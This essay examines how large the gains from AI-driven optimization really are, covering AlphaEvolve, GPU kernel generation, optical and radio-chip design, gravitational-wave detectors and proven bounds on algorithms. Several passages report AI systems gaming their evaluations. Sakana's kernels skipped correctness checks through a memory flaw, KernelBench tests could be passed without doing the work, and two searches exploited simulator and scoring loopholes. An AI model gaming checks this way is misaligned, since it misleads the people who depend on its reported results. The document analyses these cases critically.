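Google's Borg software decides which machine runs each job in the company's data centers. A machine that runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle can't accept more jobs, so the idle processors are "stranded". Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to improve the rule that ranks the machines able to take a job. It found this one:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

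Here c is the share of the machine's free processing capacity that the job would take, and m is the share of its free memory. Borg gives priority to the machine with the highest score. The terms m/c and c/m add up to 2 when c equals m and to more otherwise, so the rule favors machines where the job would use up both resources at the same rate. The terms c and m favor machines with more free processing capacity and memory.

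Suppose a job needs 4 processor cores and 16 GB of memory. A machine with 8 cores and 32 GB free has c = m = 0.5 and scores −3. A machine with 5 cores and 64 GB free has c = 0.8 and m = 0.25 and scores about −4.6. Borg would pick the machine with 8 free cores. On the other machine, the job would leave only one core free, with 48 GB of memory that few jobs could use.

The search started from the rule already in production and scored candidates in a simulator, using past workloads. The new rule also did better on recent workloads that the search had not used, so Google deployed it everywhere. Measurements across the fleet showed that it recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average.

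This is some of the best evidence for a gain in a mature system, because the baseline was the rule already in use and Google measured the whole fleet after the change. But Google took the measurements itself and hasn't published them or the amount of capacity that was stranded before. If 2% of the fleet was stranded, the new rule recovered about a third of that capacity, but if 10% was stranded, it recovered only 7%.

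### From a 23% faster kernel to 1% less training time

AlphaEvolve also improved a kernel that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles small enough for the chip's fast memory. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, the memory available and the details of the compiler, so engineers had written a rule to choose it. AlphaEvolve wrote a new rule, using half of the matrix shapes from Google engineers' own work as training examples and the other half as a test. Novikov and colleagues report that the new rule made the kernel an average of 23% faster than the engineers' rule did and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

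These two figures give the kernel's approximate share of training time. If "23%" means that the kernel takes 23% less time, its share was 1/23, or 4.3%. If it means that the kernel runs 1.23 times as fast, its time fell by 18.7% and its share was 5.3%. Either way, even an infinitely fast kernel would have cut training time by only about 4–5%. The estimate is rough because the 1% is rounded and the 23% may be an average over shapes that isn't weighted by how often each one occurs.

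The larger gain, 32%, was for FlashAttention, the standard kernel for attention, in which a language model relates each word to the others. The baseline was compiler-generated code, which Novikov and colleagues say compilers usually optimize heavily and engineers rarely edit by hand. It was therefore less mature than a kernel that experts have tuned line by line. The gain is also for one configuration of one model, and Google did not report a resulting gain for the whole model. The code that prepares the kernel's inputs and processes its outputs became 15% faster.

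In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Davis (2025) calls Google's gains impressive but says he can't evaluate them in depth, partly because Google has published too little. He also asks how much human time and computing AlphaEvolve's results required, and how many attempts failed. Google's own accounts of the labor saved differ. Its paper says AlphaEvolve replaced several months of engineering work on the Gemini kernel with days of automated experiments, while its announcement says it replaced weeks of engineering work.

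Google calls the savings considerable but doesn't give a dollar figure. For a company that spends $10 billion a year on computing, recovering 0.7% of capacity is worth about $70 million a year, if it has jobs to run on that capacity. Saving 1% on a $500 million training run is worth $5 million. But language-model prices fall tenfold a year even by the slowest estimate, so a 1% saving equals less than two days of the usual decline.

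### Stronger baselines for the 2026 results

In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported a 20% reduction in write amplification in Spanner, one of Google's main databases. Spanner writes new data to small sorted files and later merges them into larger ones, so it writes each piece of data several times. Write amplification is the amount of data the database writes divided by the amount the user asked it to write. A 20% cut would lower it from 10 to 8, for example. Merging less often also lowers write amplification, but it usually slows reads or takes up more space. Google has not reported the effect on either, so the overall saving can't be calculated from this figure.

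According to the same announcement, AlphaEvolve led to compiler strategies that make software nearly 9% smaller. This figure matches a result in *Magellan*, where Chen, Novikov and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to rewrite the rule that the LLVM compiler uses to decide when to replace a function call with a copy of the function, which is known as inlining. Copies can make a program larger. But if only one place calls the function, the compiler can delete the original afterward, and the copy may allow further simplification. AlphaEvolve's rule inlines such functions aggressively. It made more than ten of Google's production programs an average of 8.79% smaller than LLVM's hand-written rule did.

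However, Google already uses a neural network for this decision that does better than the hand-written rule, achieving an 8.52% size reduction. The new rule makes programs only about 0.3% smaller than the network does (0.9121/0.9148 = 0.997). The network was also about two years old, so a newly trained one might have matched the rule. The new rule's main advantage may be that it is only 143 lines of readable code, while LLVM's hand-written version has 2,115 and a neural network is harder to maintain than either. Chen and colleagues caution that a rule designed to balance size and speed might not be as short.

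Improving speed was much harder. The baseline already used Google's best optimization methods, including profiles of how the program runs in practice. One search stalled at 2.4% slower than LLVM's rule, and another, with a stronger language model, had not beaten it after about a week. When the stronger model continued from the weaker model's best rule, it produced a compiler that ran 0.61% faster. On another compiler task, deciding which values to keep in the processor's registers, AlphaEvolve came within 0.15% of matching the human-written rule.

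Google also announced that AlphaEvolve had found better cache policies in two days, a job that used to take people months. A cache is a small, fast memory, and its policy decides which data to discard when it fills up. *ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes that work and measures gains in instructions completed per clock cycle. On recordings of Google's workloads, the new policy was 5.3% better than SHiP, the best existing policy for them. On SPEC 2006, a long-studied set of test programs, a separate search took 18 days and gained only 0.9% over Mockingjay, the best policy from 2022.

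The difference probably comes from how much designers had already tuned cache policies for each set of programs. Designers had tuned Mockingjay for programs like SPEC, and it did worse than plain LRU on Google's workloads. Gupta and colleagues note that new cache policies typically beat the previous best by 1–3% and that these margins are shrinking. All the results come from a simulator, not a manufactured chip. The simulator's developers had written it for people acting in good faith, and at one point the search exploited a loophole in it.

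Other searches on heavily studied processor problems also produced gains of less than 1%. *Agentic Architect* (2026) describes a separate system that improved Mockingjay by 0.55% on one core and 0.44% on four. Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *ArchAgent v2*, worked on prefetching, which means loading data before the program asks for it. In two months their system generated more than 12,000 designs, and the best beat BertiGO, the human-designed winner of a 2026 contest, by 0.3%. All these gains look larger against a simpler baseline:

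| Task | Gain over a simpler baseline | Gain over the best incumbent |
|---|---|---|
| Program size | 8.8% (LLVM's rule) | 0.3% (neural network) |
| Prefetching | 3.8% (contest baseline) | 0.3% (BertiGO) |
| Cache policy, *Agentic Architect*, one core | 3.4% (LRU) | 0.55% (Mockingjay) |
| Cache policy, SPEC 2006 | 8.0% (LRU) | 0.9% (Mockingjay) |
| Cache policy, Google workloads | 8.2% (LRU) | 5.3% (SHiP) |

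### Warehouse routes and other customers

Outside Google, the best-documented AlphaEvolve result comes from FM Logistic, which runs a warehouse in Poland with more than 17,700 picking locations. Workers on electric trucks collect items for several orders in one tour, so the tour's length depends on how the software groups the orders. Klimowicz and Nawalgaria (2026), in *How FM Logistic tackled the traveling salesman problem at warehouse scale*, report that a new grouping rule improved routing efficiency by 10.4%. They expect it to save more than 15,000 km of travel a year, which implies a previous total of roughly 144,000 km.

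FM Logistic describes its old method as highly optimized, and Trans.info's *FM Logistic cuts picking routes by over 10% in AlphaEvolve ‘global first’* adds that the company had already improved the process several times. But the old method was a rule that chose whatever looked best at each step. Such rules are fast but often produce noticeably longer routes than methods that plan ahead. The new rule builds tours around dense clusters of items, simulates the distance for the most promising orders and puts back any that don't fit well. Nobody has published a comparison with the best existing software for grouping orders, so ordinary specialist methods might also have achieved some of the 10.4% gain.

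The search scored its candidates on 60 tours, a little over an hour of work. A rule can fit such a small sample too closely, and Klimowicz and Nawalgaria don't mention a separate test set. But the rule is now in production, where Trans.info reports that the company has seen an improvement of more than 10%.

Some other customers report much larger gains in statements collected by Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026) in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models after a three-week search through nearly 6,000 programs. The software company JetBrains made its programming tools 15–20% faster. Kinaxis, which makes supply-chain software, cut running time by more than 90% on benchmark data for algorithms it calls highly mature. The retailer Coolblue reports a smaller gain, a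 5% improvement in its production sales forecasts.

The customers reported all of these figures, and Google published them to promote a product, so customers with disappointing results are unlikely to be included. A 90% cut in running time suggests that Kinaxis had tuned its algorithms mainly for forecast quality rather than speed.

### Sakana's hundredfold speedups

In February 2025, the Japanese start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 401*, quotes the company's claim that these kernels ran up to 10–100 times as fast as those in PyTorch, a popular framework for building AI models.

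The claim was discredited within days. According to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report, one user found that Sakana's system made training three times slower. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI blamed a subtle bug and said the wildly different results from Sakana's two benchmark runs should have been a warning. In its correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, Sakana said the system had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let kernels skip the correctness check in a number of cases. Sakana apologized, strengthened its tests and promised to revise its paper.

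*LLM4LLM* (2026) lists much smaller speedups for the same system. On problems that each combine several operations, 82% of the system's kernels were correct, and the geometric mean speedup over PyTorch was 1.21×, or about 18% less time.

False speedups of this kind are common. The Sakana problems came from KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel-writing tasks. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes several ways a program can pass the test without doing the work. For example, a kernel that does nothing can pass if the test reads its answer from memory that still contains the correct result of an earlier run. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) cites an estimate that the original tests overstated correctness by 31% on the simplest problems.

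### Verified speedups and expert kernels

In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) nearly reported a false speedup. One of their kernels appeared to be 283 times as fast as PyTorch but had written only 0.3% of its output. The test accepted any value within 0.01 of the correct one, and the correct values in that problem were around 0.0000025, so an output of all zeros would have passed.

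They then checked every claimed speedup with stricter tests and compared each kernel with the fastest of three PyTorch baselines. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 wrote correct kernels for 91% of 56 single-operation problems but beat the baseline on only 22, so it gained nothing on the typical problem. Among those 22, the median speedup was 1.235x, which cut running time by 19%, and the best was 3.06x. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so these figures may already understate what is possible.

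PyTorch is also a fairly weak baseline, because it has to handle any combination of operations. One successful kernel for multiplying triangular matrices computed only the half of the result that isn't zero, while PyTorch computed everything and then erased half. Newer tests such as *FastKernels* (2026) use the kernels in production software as the baseline.

In the limited evidence available, automatically written kernels compare surprisingly well with expert ones. *Ask, Don't Equip*, a November 2026 paper by KernelSeek's developers, reports that their agent wrote attention kernels for two generations of Nvidia processors without using any of Nvidia's code libraries. Both kernels were correct in every case tested, and on average both were faster than the latest expert versions, FlashAttention-3 and FlashAttention-4, though in one case the agent's kernel ran at only 0.94 times the expert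 speed. KernelSeek's developers ran the comparison themselves, but they timed each pair of kernels on identical inputs and the same processor.

*Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes kernels that LLM agents developed, some with human help, for a contest on Nvidia's B200 processor. They were compared with those in FlashInfer, a library of kernels for running language models. The new kernel for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each word, ran 1.62 times as fast as FlashInfer's. The gain was smallest where FlashInfer's kernel was already close to the new design. Kernels developed with human help were faster than the fully automatic ones, so part of these gains came from the engineers.

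Meta gives similar figures for its own systems. *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports speedups of 1.5 to 2 times on production workloads and a drop in development time from weeks to hours. Much of the gain in one example came from fusion, in which a single kernel does the work of several and avoids moving intermediate results through memory. Meta says these kernels match expert work, so the baseline may have been standard code that no expert had specialized for the task.

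### How much of the running time can better kernels reach?

Agarwal and colleagues also measured where seven AI workloads spend their time. When running two language models, the processors spent 80–86% of their time in matrix multiplication and attention kernels that experts had already tuned. Only 9–17% went to the kind of simpler operations on which GPT-5.6 had beaten PyTorch.

Agarwal and colleagues project that new kernels would make these language models 1.3–2.5% faster overall. That is probably too high, because they used the success rate and median speedup from their tests on recommendation systems. With the figures from the 56 general problems, the gain would be about 0.7–1.3%. For a recommendation system, where 58% of the time goes to operations that are easier to improve, they project 8.6%. Their largest speedup there was nearly sevenfold, from a kernel that combined eight table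 lookups into one.

These projections assume that nobody can improve the expert-tuned kernels. Agarwal and colleagues label them "already optimal" because they come from well-known libraries, without measuring how close each is to the hardware's limit. The results on attention kernels and on Gemini's matrix kernel contradict that label. If a language model spends 80% of its time in expert-tuned kernels, a new design that cut that time by 10% would reduce the total running time by 8%, far more than improving all the simpler operations would.

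Hardware limits how much speed further tuning can add. FlashAttention-3 (2024) reported reaching up to 75% of the peak arithmetic rate of Nvidia's H100. A perfect kernel could run at most a third faster than that on the same chip.

Some routines are limited by memory speed instead. At the end of each training step, a program must read every parameter of the model and its gradient (the direction in which to adjust it), then write the new parameter. For a model with 14.7 billion parameters, this moves about 88 GB. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that their processor could move 1.5 TB per second in practice, so the step should take at least 59 milliseconds. The existing code took 56, so the processor can move data slightly faster than they estimated. At its nominal rate of about 2 TB per second, the step would take 44 milliseconds, so no code that moves the same data could save more than about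 a fifth of the time. A program can get below 44 milliseconds only by moving less data, for instance by updating each parameter as soon as its gradient is ready, so that it never reads the gradient back from memory.

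## Are gains larger where design practice is young?

Searches on heavily tuned software have often beaten the best existing method by less than 1%, while researchers report improvements of tenfold or more on optical chips, gravitational-wave detectors and quantum circuits. A natural hypothesis is that optimizers gain most where people have few established design rules or can't picture the physics, and least where many experts have competed for decades. Cache policies fit this pattern, since ArchAgent gained much more on Google's own workloads than on test programs that designers had studied for years.

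The hypothesis is hard to test because a young field often has no strong existing design to compare against. A large gain may then come from a weak baseline, whether or not the physics is hard to picture.

### An optical chip grown from its specification

Optical chips guide light through thin strips of silicon called waveguides. One waveguide can carry several streams of data if each uses its own wavelength, and a splitter separates them at the far end. Engineers usually choose a known structure for the splitter and adjust two to six of its dimensions by simulation.

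Inverse design starts from the desired response instead. Piggott, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact and broadband on-chip wavelength demultiplexer*, began with an empty square, 2.8 micrometers on a side, with one waveguide entering and two leaving. They specified that more than 90% of the light at 1,300 nanometers should leave through the first output and less than 1% through the second, and the reverse at 1,550 nanometers. A program then filled in the square:

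1. It let the material at each point have any optical property between those of air and silicon.
2. It required the light to meet the specification, even if that broke the laws of electromagnetism, and adjusted the material to make the violation as small as possible.
3. It then enforced those laws and improved the performance with an adjoint gradient, the method that aircraft designers use for wings.
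4. It converted the result to pure silicon and air with sharp boundaries, and continued to improve it.
5. It scored the design at ten wavelengths instead of two, because designs that work over a wide range tend to tolerate manufacturing errors.

This took about 36 hours on one server. The splitter is far smaller than conventional ones, which measure tens to hundreds of micrometers across. Piggott and colleagues cite one that is 70 by 60 micrometers, about 540 times the area of the optimized splitter. But that type usually separates more than two wavelengths, so the two parts probably don't do the same job.

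The finished splitter had a measured loss of 2–4 dB, which means that 37–60% of the light didn't reach the right output, compared with a target of under 10%. Piggott and colleagues blame imperfect fabrication. *Inverse design and demonstration of a compact on-chip narrowband three-channel wavelength demultiplexer* (Su, Piggott and colleagues, 2017) reports a similar shortfall for a three-wavelength splitter, which lost 30% of the light in simulation and 41% in measurement. That splitter covers about 25 square micrometers, compared with hundreds to thousands for conventional splitters.

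The reduction in size is very large, but Piggott and colleagues give no loss figures for conventional splitters, and an engineer with room to spare may prefer a bigger part that loses less light. The earlier compact splitter they cite also came from topology optimization, so human designs were never a strong baseline for small size.

### Machine-designed radio chips

Radio chips contain metal coils and lines that filter signals and pass power between transistors. These parts are hard to design together because they interact with each other and with the circuit, so engineers start from a library of standard shapes and tune them. In *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers* (2023), Karahan, Liu and Sengupta see no reason to believe that such designs are close to the best possible.

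Kaushik Sengupta's group at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how any flat pattern of metal behaves, so that a search could try many patterns without a slow simulation of each. The group's 2023 amplifier works from 30 to 94 GHz with an efficiency of 16–24.7%. Electronics Online's *Researchers leverage AI for wireless chip design* says that work the group published in 2024 cut weeks of skilled work to hours, and that the designs often perform much better than the best standard chips. Electronics For You reports more cautiously that the layouts in fabricated circuits matched those of experienced engineers and in some cases outperformed them.

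A group at the University of Southern California uses several metal layers, where the earlier Princeton work used one. Gruet (2026) describes the method in *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before*. The program starts from a familiar shape such as a spiral, adds or removes a tiny square of metal, simulates the whole circuit and keeps the change if performance improves. A factory has made the chips, and the amplifiers reached over 30% efficiency. Hossein Hashemi, who leads the work and has designed radio chips for nearly 30 years, can't explain why the layouts work better than his own. But Gruet's article, which the university published, doesn't give the efficiency of the best conventional amplifier. The figure isn't comparable with Princeton's either, because efficiency usually falls when an amplifier covers a very wide band.

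The best comparisons with conventional designs involve larger amplifiers on circuit boards. A base station's amplifier has to handle brief peaks but mostly runs well below full power, where ordinary amplifiers waste a lot of energy. A Doherty amplifier, a type invented in 1936, reduces the waste with a second transistor that switches on only near the peaks. In *Deep Learning-Driven Black-Box Doherty Power Amplifier With Pixelated Output Combiner*, Zhou, Chang and Widén (2026) automated the design of the metal network that combines the two transistors' outputs. The network is a 15-by-15 grid of squares, each metal or empty, which allows about 10⁶⁷ patterns. The team simulated 77,000 patterns to train a neural network, and a genetic algorithm used its predictions to search for patterns with the required behavior.

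They built and measured two prototypes. The table compares them with three of the 11 conventional amplifiers on their list.

| Amplifier | Efficiency at full power | Efficiency at reduced power |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-designed, first prototype | 74% | 55% at one-eighth power |
| Machine-designed, second prototype | 76% | 52% at one-eighth power |
| Conventional, 2016 | 68% | 52% at one-eighth power |
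| Conventional, 2022 | 68% | 64% at one-eighth power |
| Conventional, 2023 | 76% | 74% at one-quarter power |

The 2016 amplifier is the closest match, because its designers used the same theory to work out what the network should do. The two machine-designed prototypes were 6–8 percentage points more efficient than the 2016 amplifier at full power and 0–3 points more efficient at one-eighth power, and their networks take up about the same area relative to the wavelength. The 2022 design, which uses a more complicated circuit, was clearly more efficient than both prototypes at reduced power. The prototypes were more efficient in simulation than in measurement, with simulated efficiencies of over 78% at full power and over 60% at one-eighth power.

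A second machine-designed amplifier also had mixed results. In *Inverse Design of Compact and Wideband Inverted Doherty Power Amplifiers*, Zhou, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured efficiencies of 51–63% at full power and 48–54% at one-quarter power. Two conventional Doherty amplifiers reached 48–55% and 34–45%, over narrower bands. But two amplifiers with a different architecture reached 60–74% and 48–64%. Changing the architecture seems to have helped at least as much as using a search to choose the metal pattern.

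### A search for gravitational-wave detectors

LIGO, the US observatory that first detected a gravitational wave in 2015, bounces laser light along two four-kilometer arms to measure changes in their relative length smaller than the width of a proton. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the physicist Aephraim Steinberg says that thousands of people have thought deeply about LIGO for 40 years. But Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* estimates that researchers have explored only perhaps ten basic layouts in 60 years.

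Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, searched for new detector layouts by describing each layout with continuous numbers. They simulated a grid of cells, each with four mirrors around either a beam splitter or a device that routes light one way. Lasers and low-noise "squeezed" light can enter from three sides of the grid, and a detector measures the light at the fourth. A fully transparent mirror has no effect, so the program can add or remove a mirror by changing its transparency. A 3-by-3 grid has up to 187 adjustable numbers.

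Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 gradient searches in parallel. It started most new searches from the best designs so far and removed parts that made no difference. It scored each design by its sensitivity at 100 frequencies, with penalties for laser power that would damage the optics. When the team used fewer frequencies, the search placed narrow resonances exactly on them, another case of a search exploiting the way its designs are scored. The project used about 1.5 million CPU-hours.

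The baseline was LIGO Voyager, a proposed upgrade that nobody has built. Krenn and colleagues re-tuned more than 50 of its settings for each target, so that any remaining gain had to come from the layout. This removed a lot of the apparent improvement in some bands:

| Target signal | Best gain in sensitivity over original Voyager | Best gain over re-tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| All sources, 20–5,000 Hz | 6.8 times | 4.2 times |
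| Very early black holes, 10–30 Hz | 9.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Supernovae, 200–1,000 Hz | 5.0 times | 4.0 times |
| Merged neutron stars, 800–3,000 Hz | 9.0 times | 5.3 times |

These are gains at the most favorable frequency, and the averages are lower. For supernovae the average gain was only 1.6 times.

The widely reported 50-fold increase in observable volume applies only to the vibrations of the object left behind when two neutron stars merge, a signal nobody has yet observed. A detector that is twice as sensitive can detect signals from twice as far away, so it covers eight times the volume. A 50-fold increase in volume therefore needs only about 3.7 times the sensitivity. The 2023 version of the paper gives 4.1 times the sensitivity and 68.7 times the expected rate of detections. For black-hole mergers across the whole band, Caltech Experimental Gravity gives an increase in volume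 of two to five times, which corresponds to 1.3–1.7 times the sensitivity.

Nobody has built any of the designs, and a working detector would probably gain less. Krenn and colleagues simplified the neutron-star layout to make it easier to understand, which halved its sensitivity and, by the cube rule, would reduce the gain in volume to six- to ninefold. The main comparisons also leave out thermal noise, which comes from the random motion of atoms in the mirrors' coatings. The first simplified designs had so much of it that the team optimized them again with longer distances between mirrors. The broadband design needs better coatings to achieve its full gain at low frequencies.

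The search also found ideas that people had already published. Most of the layouts that the team examined send laser light into the arms from the side, much as the physicist Ronald Drever and a 2023 paper had proposed. One design adds a three-kilometer ring to circulate the light, an idea that Rana Adhikari traces to theories that Russian physicists developed decades ago but nobody had tested. Adhikari told Quanta Magazine that LIGO would have been "something like 10 or 15%" more sensitive all along if its builders had known what the search found. Other tricks remain unexplained, according to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*.

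In 2024, a team in China built a smaller machine-designed experiment, and it worked. The experiment used a method that software from Mario Krenn's group had found for entangling two particles that have never met. The method is simpler than the one physicists proposed in 1993.

### Quantum circuits

A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations on a quantum processor. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that circuits AlphaEvolve had suggested for simulating molecules on Google's Willow processor had a tenth of the error of conventionally optimized ones. Google credits these circuits with making the simulations possible on Willow.

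Google's announcement doesn't define the error, which could come from the processor's imperfect operations or from a short circuit that only approximates how the molecule behaves. If each source contributed 5% and a better circuit cut only the approximation error to a tenth, the total would fall from 10% to 5.5%. Google also doesn't say who optimized the baseline circuits or for how long. Quantum programming has far fewer settled design rules than warehouse routing or processor caches, so the tenfold gain fits the hypothesis, but it is weak evidence without a stronger baseline.

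### Putting the gains in the same units

A gain stated as a ratio of volumes, areas or errors can look much larger than one stated as a percentage, as engineers do for weight or cost. Astronomers have good reason to quote volume, because it determines how many events they can expect to see. But an 8.5% cut in a wing's drag would also become a factor of 1.3 if it were cubed. The table converts the main results into percentage reductions of a more basic quantity.

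| Result | Reported or measured gain | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Detector for merged neutron stars | about 50 times the volume | 73% less noise |
| Detector for all sources | 2–5 times the volume | 21–42% less noise |
| Adhikari's estimate for LIGO | 10–15% more sensitivity | 9–13% less noise |
| Quantum circuits | one-tenth of the error | 90% less error |
| Two-wavelength splitter | about 1/540 of the area | 96% less width |
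| Doherty amplifier, against the 2016 design | 74–76% efficiency instead of 68% | 19–25% less wasted power at full power |

Most of these gains are still well above the 0.3–5% that searches achieved over the best cache policies and prefetchers. But the detector figures come from simulations, the splitter loses some light, and the amplifier's advantage over other conventional designs is much smaller.

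### New objectives and old ones

Contrary to the hypothesis, some old fields have produced large gains over strong baselines, as with Nvidia's learned adders and OpenAI's work on the exponent of matrix multiplication. The Doherty amplifier results are a weaker exception, with modest gains from a young method, pixel-by-pixel design of radio circuits. But companies have had strong reasons to improve these amplifiers for decades, so modest gains may be what the hypothesis predicts.

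Even when an engineering problem is old, the method used as a baseline may be new. Power engineers have worked since the 1960s on how to run a grid's generators at the lowest cost without overloading its lines. Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which a neural network found a workable solution to this problem from 14% to over 88%. The baseline was Google's own network rather than the established software, so the increase doesn't show how much that software could be improved.

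How much earlier work went into the same objective probably predicts gains better than the age of the field does. This would explain the large gains on GE's engine bracket, which engineers had little reason to make light, and on the ST5 antenna, which had to meet a new specification. Conventional optical splitters were large partly because their designers had priorities other than size.

The detector search allows a more controlled comparison, because the program, the physics and the baseline layout were the same for every target. For signals from merged neutron stars, which existing detectors are poorly suited to detecting, the new layouts were about 3.7 times as sensitive as the baseline. For the broad range of signals that LIGO's designers had worked on for decades, they were 1.3–1.7 times as sensitive. Part of this difference may come from the frequency ranges themselves, since a detector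 for a narrow band can give up sensitivity at other frequencies.

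## How far are the best designs from proven limits?

When a search improves an established design by only 0.5%, either little was left to gain or the search missed larger gains. The size of past gains is a poor guide to which is true. People lowered the exponent of matrix multiplication by only 0.004 between 1990 and 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *New Breakthrough Brings Matrix Multiplication Closer to Ideal* (2024), the computer scientist François Le Gall calls the numerical improvements since 1987 "small and … extremely difficult to obtain". The true value turned out to be 2.25, so the small gains didn't mean that 2.37 was close to the limit.

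Much of that gap didn't even need a complicated construction. Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, isolate one inequality at the center of OpenAI's proof and apply it to a simple tensor that Strassen published in 1987. For a tensor of size n, this gives

ω ≤ 3 log(n + 1) / log(2n)

which is 2.3211 for n = 3. That one step closes 41% of the gap between the 2025 record and the true exponent, while Dupont and colleagues' search closed 0.13%.

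A proven bound can distinguish the two explanations, provided that it covers the right problem.

### What a bound covers

A bound holds only under its assumptions. Rudich and Rousseau (2026) proved in *Lower Bound of 22 for 3x3 Matrix Multiplication over Z* that a scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices needs at least 22 multiplications if it uses integer coefficients and also works when the entries are blocks. They also cite a method that needs only 21, which doesn't contradict the bound because, like Winograd's trick, it works only when the entries are plain numbers.

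Bounds on physical designs usually assume a material and ignore manufacturing. A minimum weight for steel doesn't apply to carbon fiber, and a design that reaches the minimum may have parts too thin to make. A different shape can also beat a bound. Lyu and colleagues' optimized wing came close to the theoretical minimum for one component of drag, but that minimum is for a flat wing, and a wing with upturned tips can go lower.

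A bound can also be correct but far too low to be useful. Sorting has good examples of both kinds.

### Sorting networks with nothing left to remove

The table gives the fewest compare-and-swap steps, or comparators, that a sorting network needs for each number of items, next to a simpler limit from counting. *An Answer to the Bose–Nelson Sorting Problem for 11 and 12 Channels* (Harder, 2020) lists the fewest comparators.

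| Items | Fewest comparators in a network | Limit from counting |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 9 | 7 |
| 7 | 16 | 13 |
| 9 | 25 | 19 |
| 11 | 35 | 26 |

The counting limit is easy to prove because each comparison has two outcomes, so c comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᶜ orders. Eleven items have about 40 million possible orders, so sorting them takes at least 26 comparisons. The 35-comparator network is the smallest possible, even though this limit is 26% lower. The limit covers every method that sorts by comparing items, including methods that choose each comparison based on earlier results. One such method sorts 11 items with 26 comparisons, but it needs unpredictable branches, which slow down modern processors.

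Proving the higher limit was much harder. Eleven items allow 55 different comparators, so there are about 10⁵⁹ lists of 34. Harder's program avoids most of them with a few shortcuts:

- A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts everything, so the program needs to consider only 2,048 inputs.
- After some comparators have run, all that matters is which lists can still occur. Two partial networks that leave the same set of lists, apart from the order of the positions, need the same number of further comparators.
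- If one set of lists contains another, the larger set needs at least as many further comparators.

The program recorded its reasoning in a certificate, which Harder checked with a second, formally verified program. The result for 12 items follows from an older theorem: the smallest network for n items has at least log₂(n), rounded up, more comparators than the smallest for n − 1. Since 11 items need 35 comparators, 12 need at least 35 + 4 = 39, and a network with 39 was already known.

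Human designers had reached these limits decades before anyone could prove it. Robert Floyd found the network for nine items in 1964 and Abraham Waksman the one for ten in 1969. Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues proved both optimal in *Twenty-Five Comparators is Optimal when Sorting Nine Inputs (and Twenty-Nine for Ten)* (2014). Harder notes that every minimum proved so far has equaled the size of the best network already known. The best possible gain for an optimizer on these problems was therefore 0%.

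The limit depends on what the designer wants to minimize. Comparators that use different items can run at the same time, in the same layer, so a chip designer may care more about the number of layers than the number of comparators. Fonollosa (2018), in *Joint Size and Depth Optimization of Sorting Networks*, proved that no network for ten items has both the fewest possible comparators and the fewest possible layers. Networks with the minimum 29 comparators need eight layers, and networks with the minimum seven layers need 31 comparators.

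AlphaDev's routine for sorting three items has 17 instructions, which is the proven minimum only for certain types of instruction. The proof covers only the routine's length, and no one has proved a useful limit on the running time of such routines.

### Small matrices

Strassen's seven multiplications for 2×2 matrices have been known to be optimal since 1971. AI has recently helped prove limits for slightly larger matrices. *New lower bounds on tensor rank of (n,2,m) matrix multiplication with GPT-6* (2026) shows that multiplying a 3×2 matrix by a 2×m matrix takes at least (24m + 2)/5 multiplications, rounded up, when m is 3 or more. For m from 3 to 6, the bound is 15, 20, 25 and 30, exactly the numbers used in schemes by John Hopcroft and Leslie Kerr. At m = 7, the bound is 34 and their scheme needs 35, so at most one multiplication could be saved.

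The best known scheme for multiplying 3×3 matrices has used 23 multiplications since 1976. From 2003 until this year, the best lower bound was 19, which left room to save at most 4 of the 23, or 17%. Perminov cites an October 2026 proof by Andrey Ivanov that raises the bound to 21 for every kind of coefficient. That halves the largest possible saving to 2 of 23, or 8.7%, although the best known scheme hasn't changed.

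If the coefficients must be integers, no scheme for multiplying 3x3 matrices can use fewer multiplications than the best known one, which uses 23. Tomar (2026), in *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23*, proved that 22 multiplications aren't enough in arithmetic modulo 2. Replacing each integer coefficient with its remainder modulo 2 turns any integer scheme into a scheme modulo 2, so the same bound applies. Schemes with fractions such as 1/2 could still do better, because 1/2 has no remainder modulo 2.

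Tomar starts by assuming that a scheme with 22 multiplications exists. Each one multiplies a sum of entries of the first matrix by a sum of entries of the second. Modulo 2, there are 511 possible sums for the first matrix, so there are about 10³⁸ ways to choose 22 different ones. Tomar rules most of them out by setting certain sums to zero. Every multiplication that uses one of those sums disappears, but the rest must still solve the restricted problem. If that problem needs at least 21 multiplications, at most one can have disappeared. Setting a single sum to zero always leaves a problem that needs at least 21, so no sum can appear twice. Many such restrictions, along with other constraints, left 75,327,600 sets of sums that weren't equivalent by symmetry. A computer search found no way to complete any of these sets into a working scheme. Tomar checked the whole proof in Lean.

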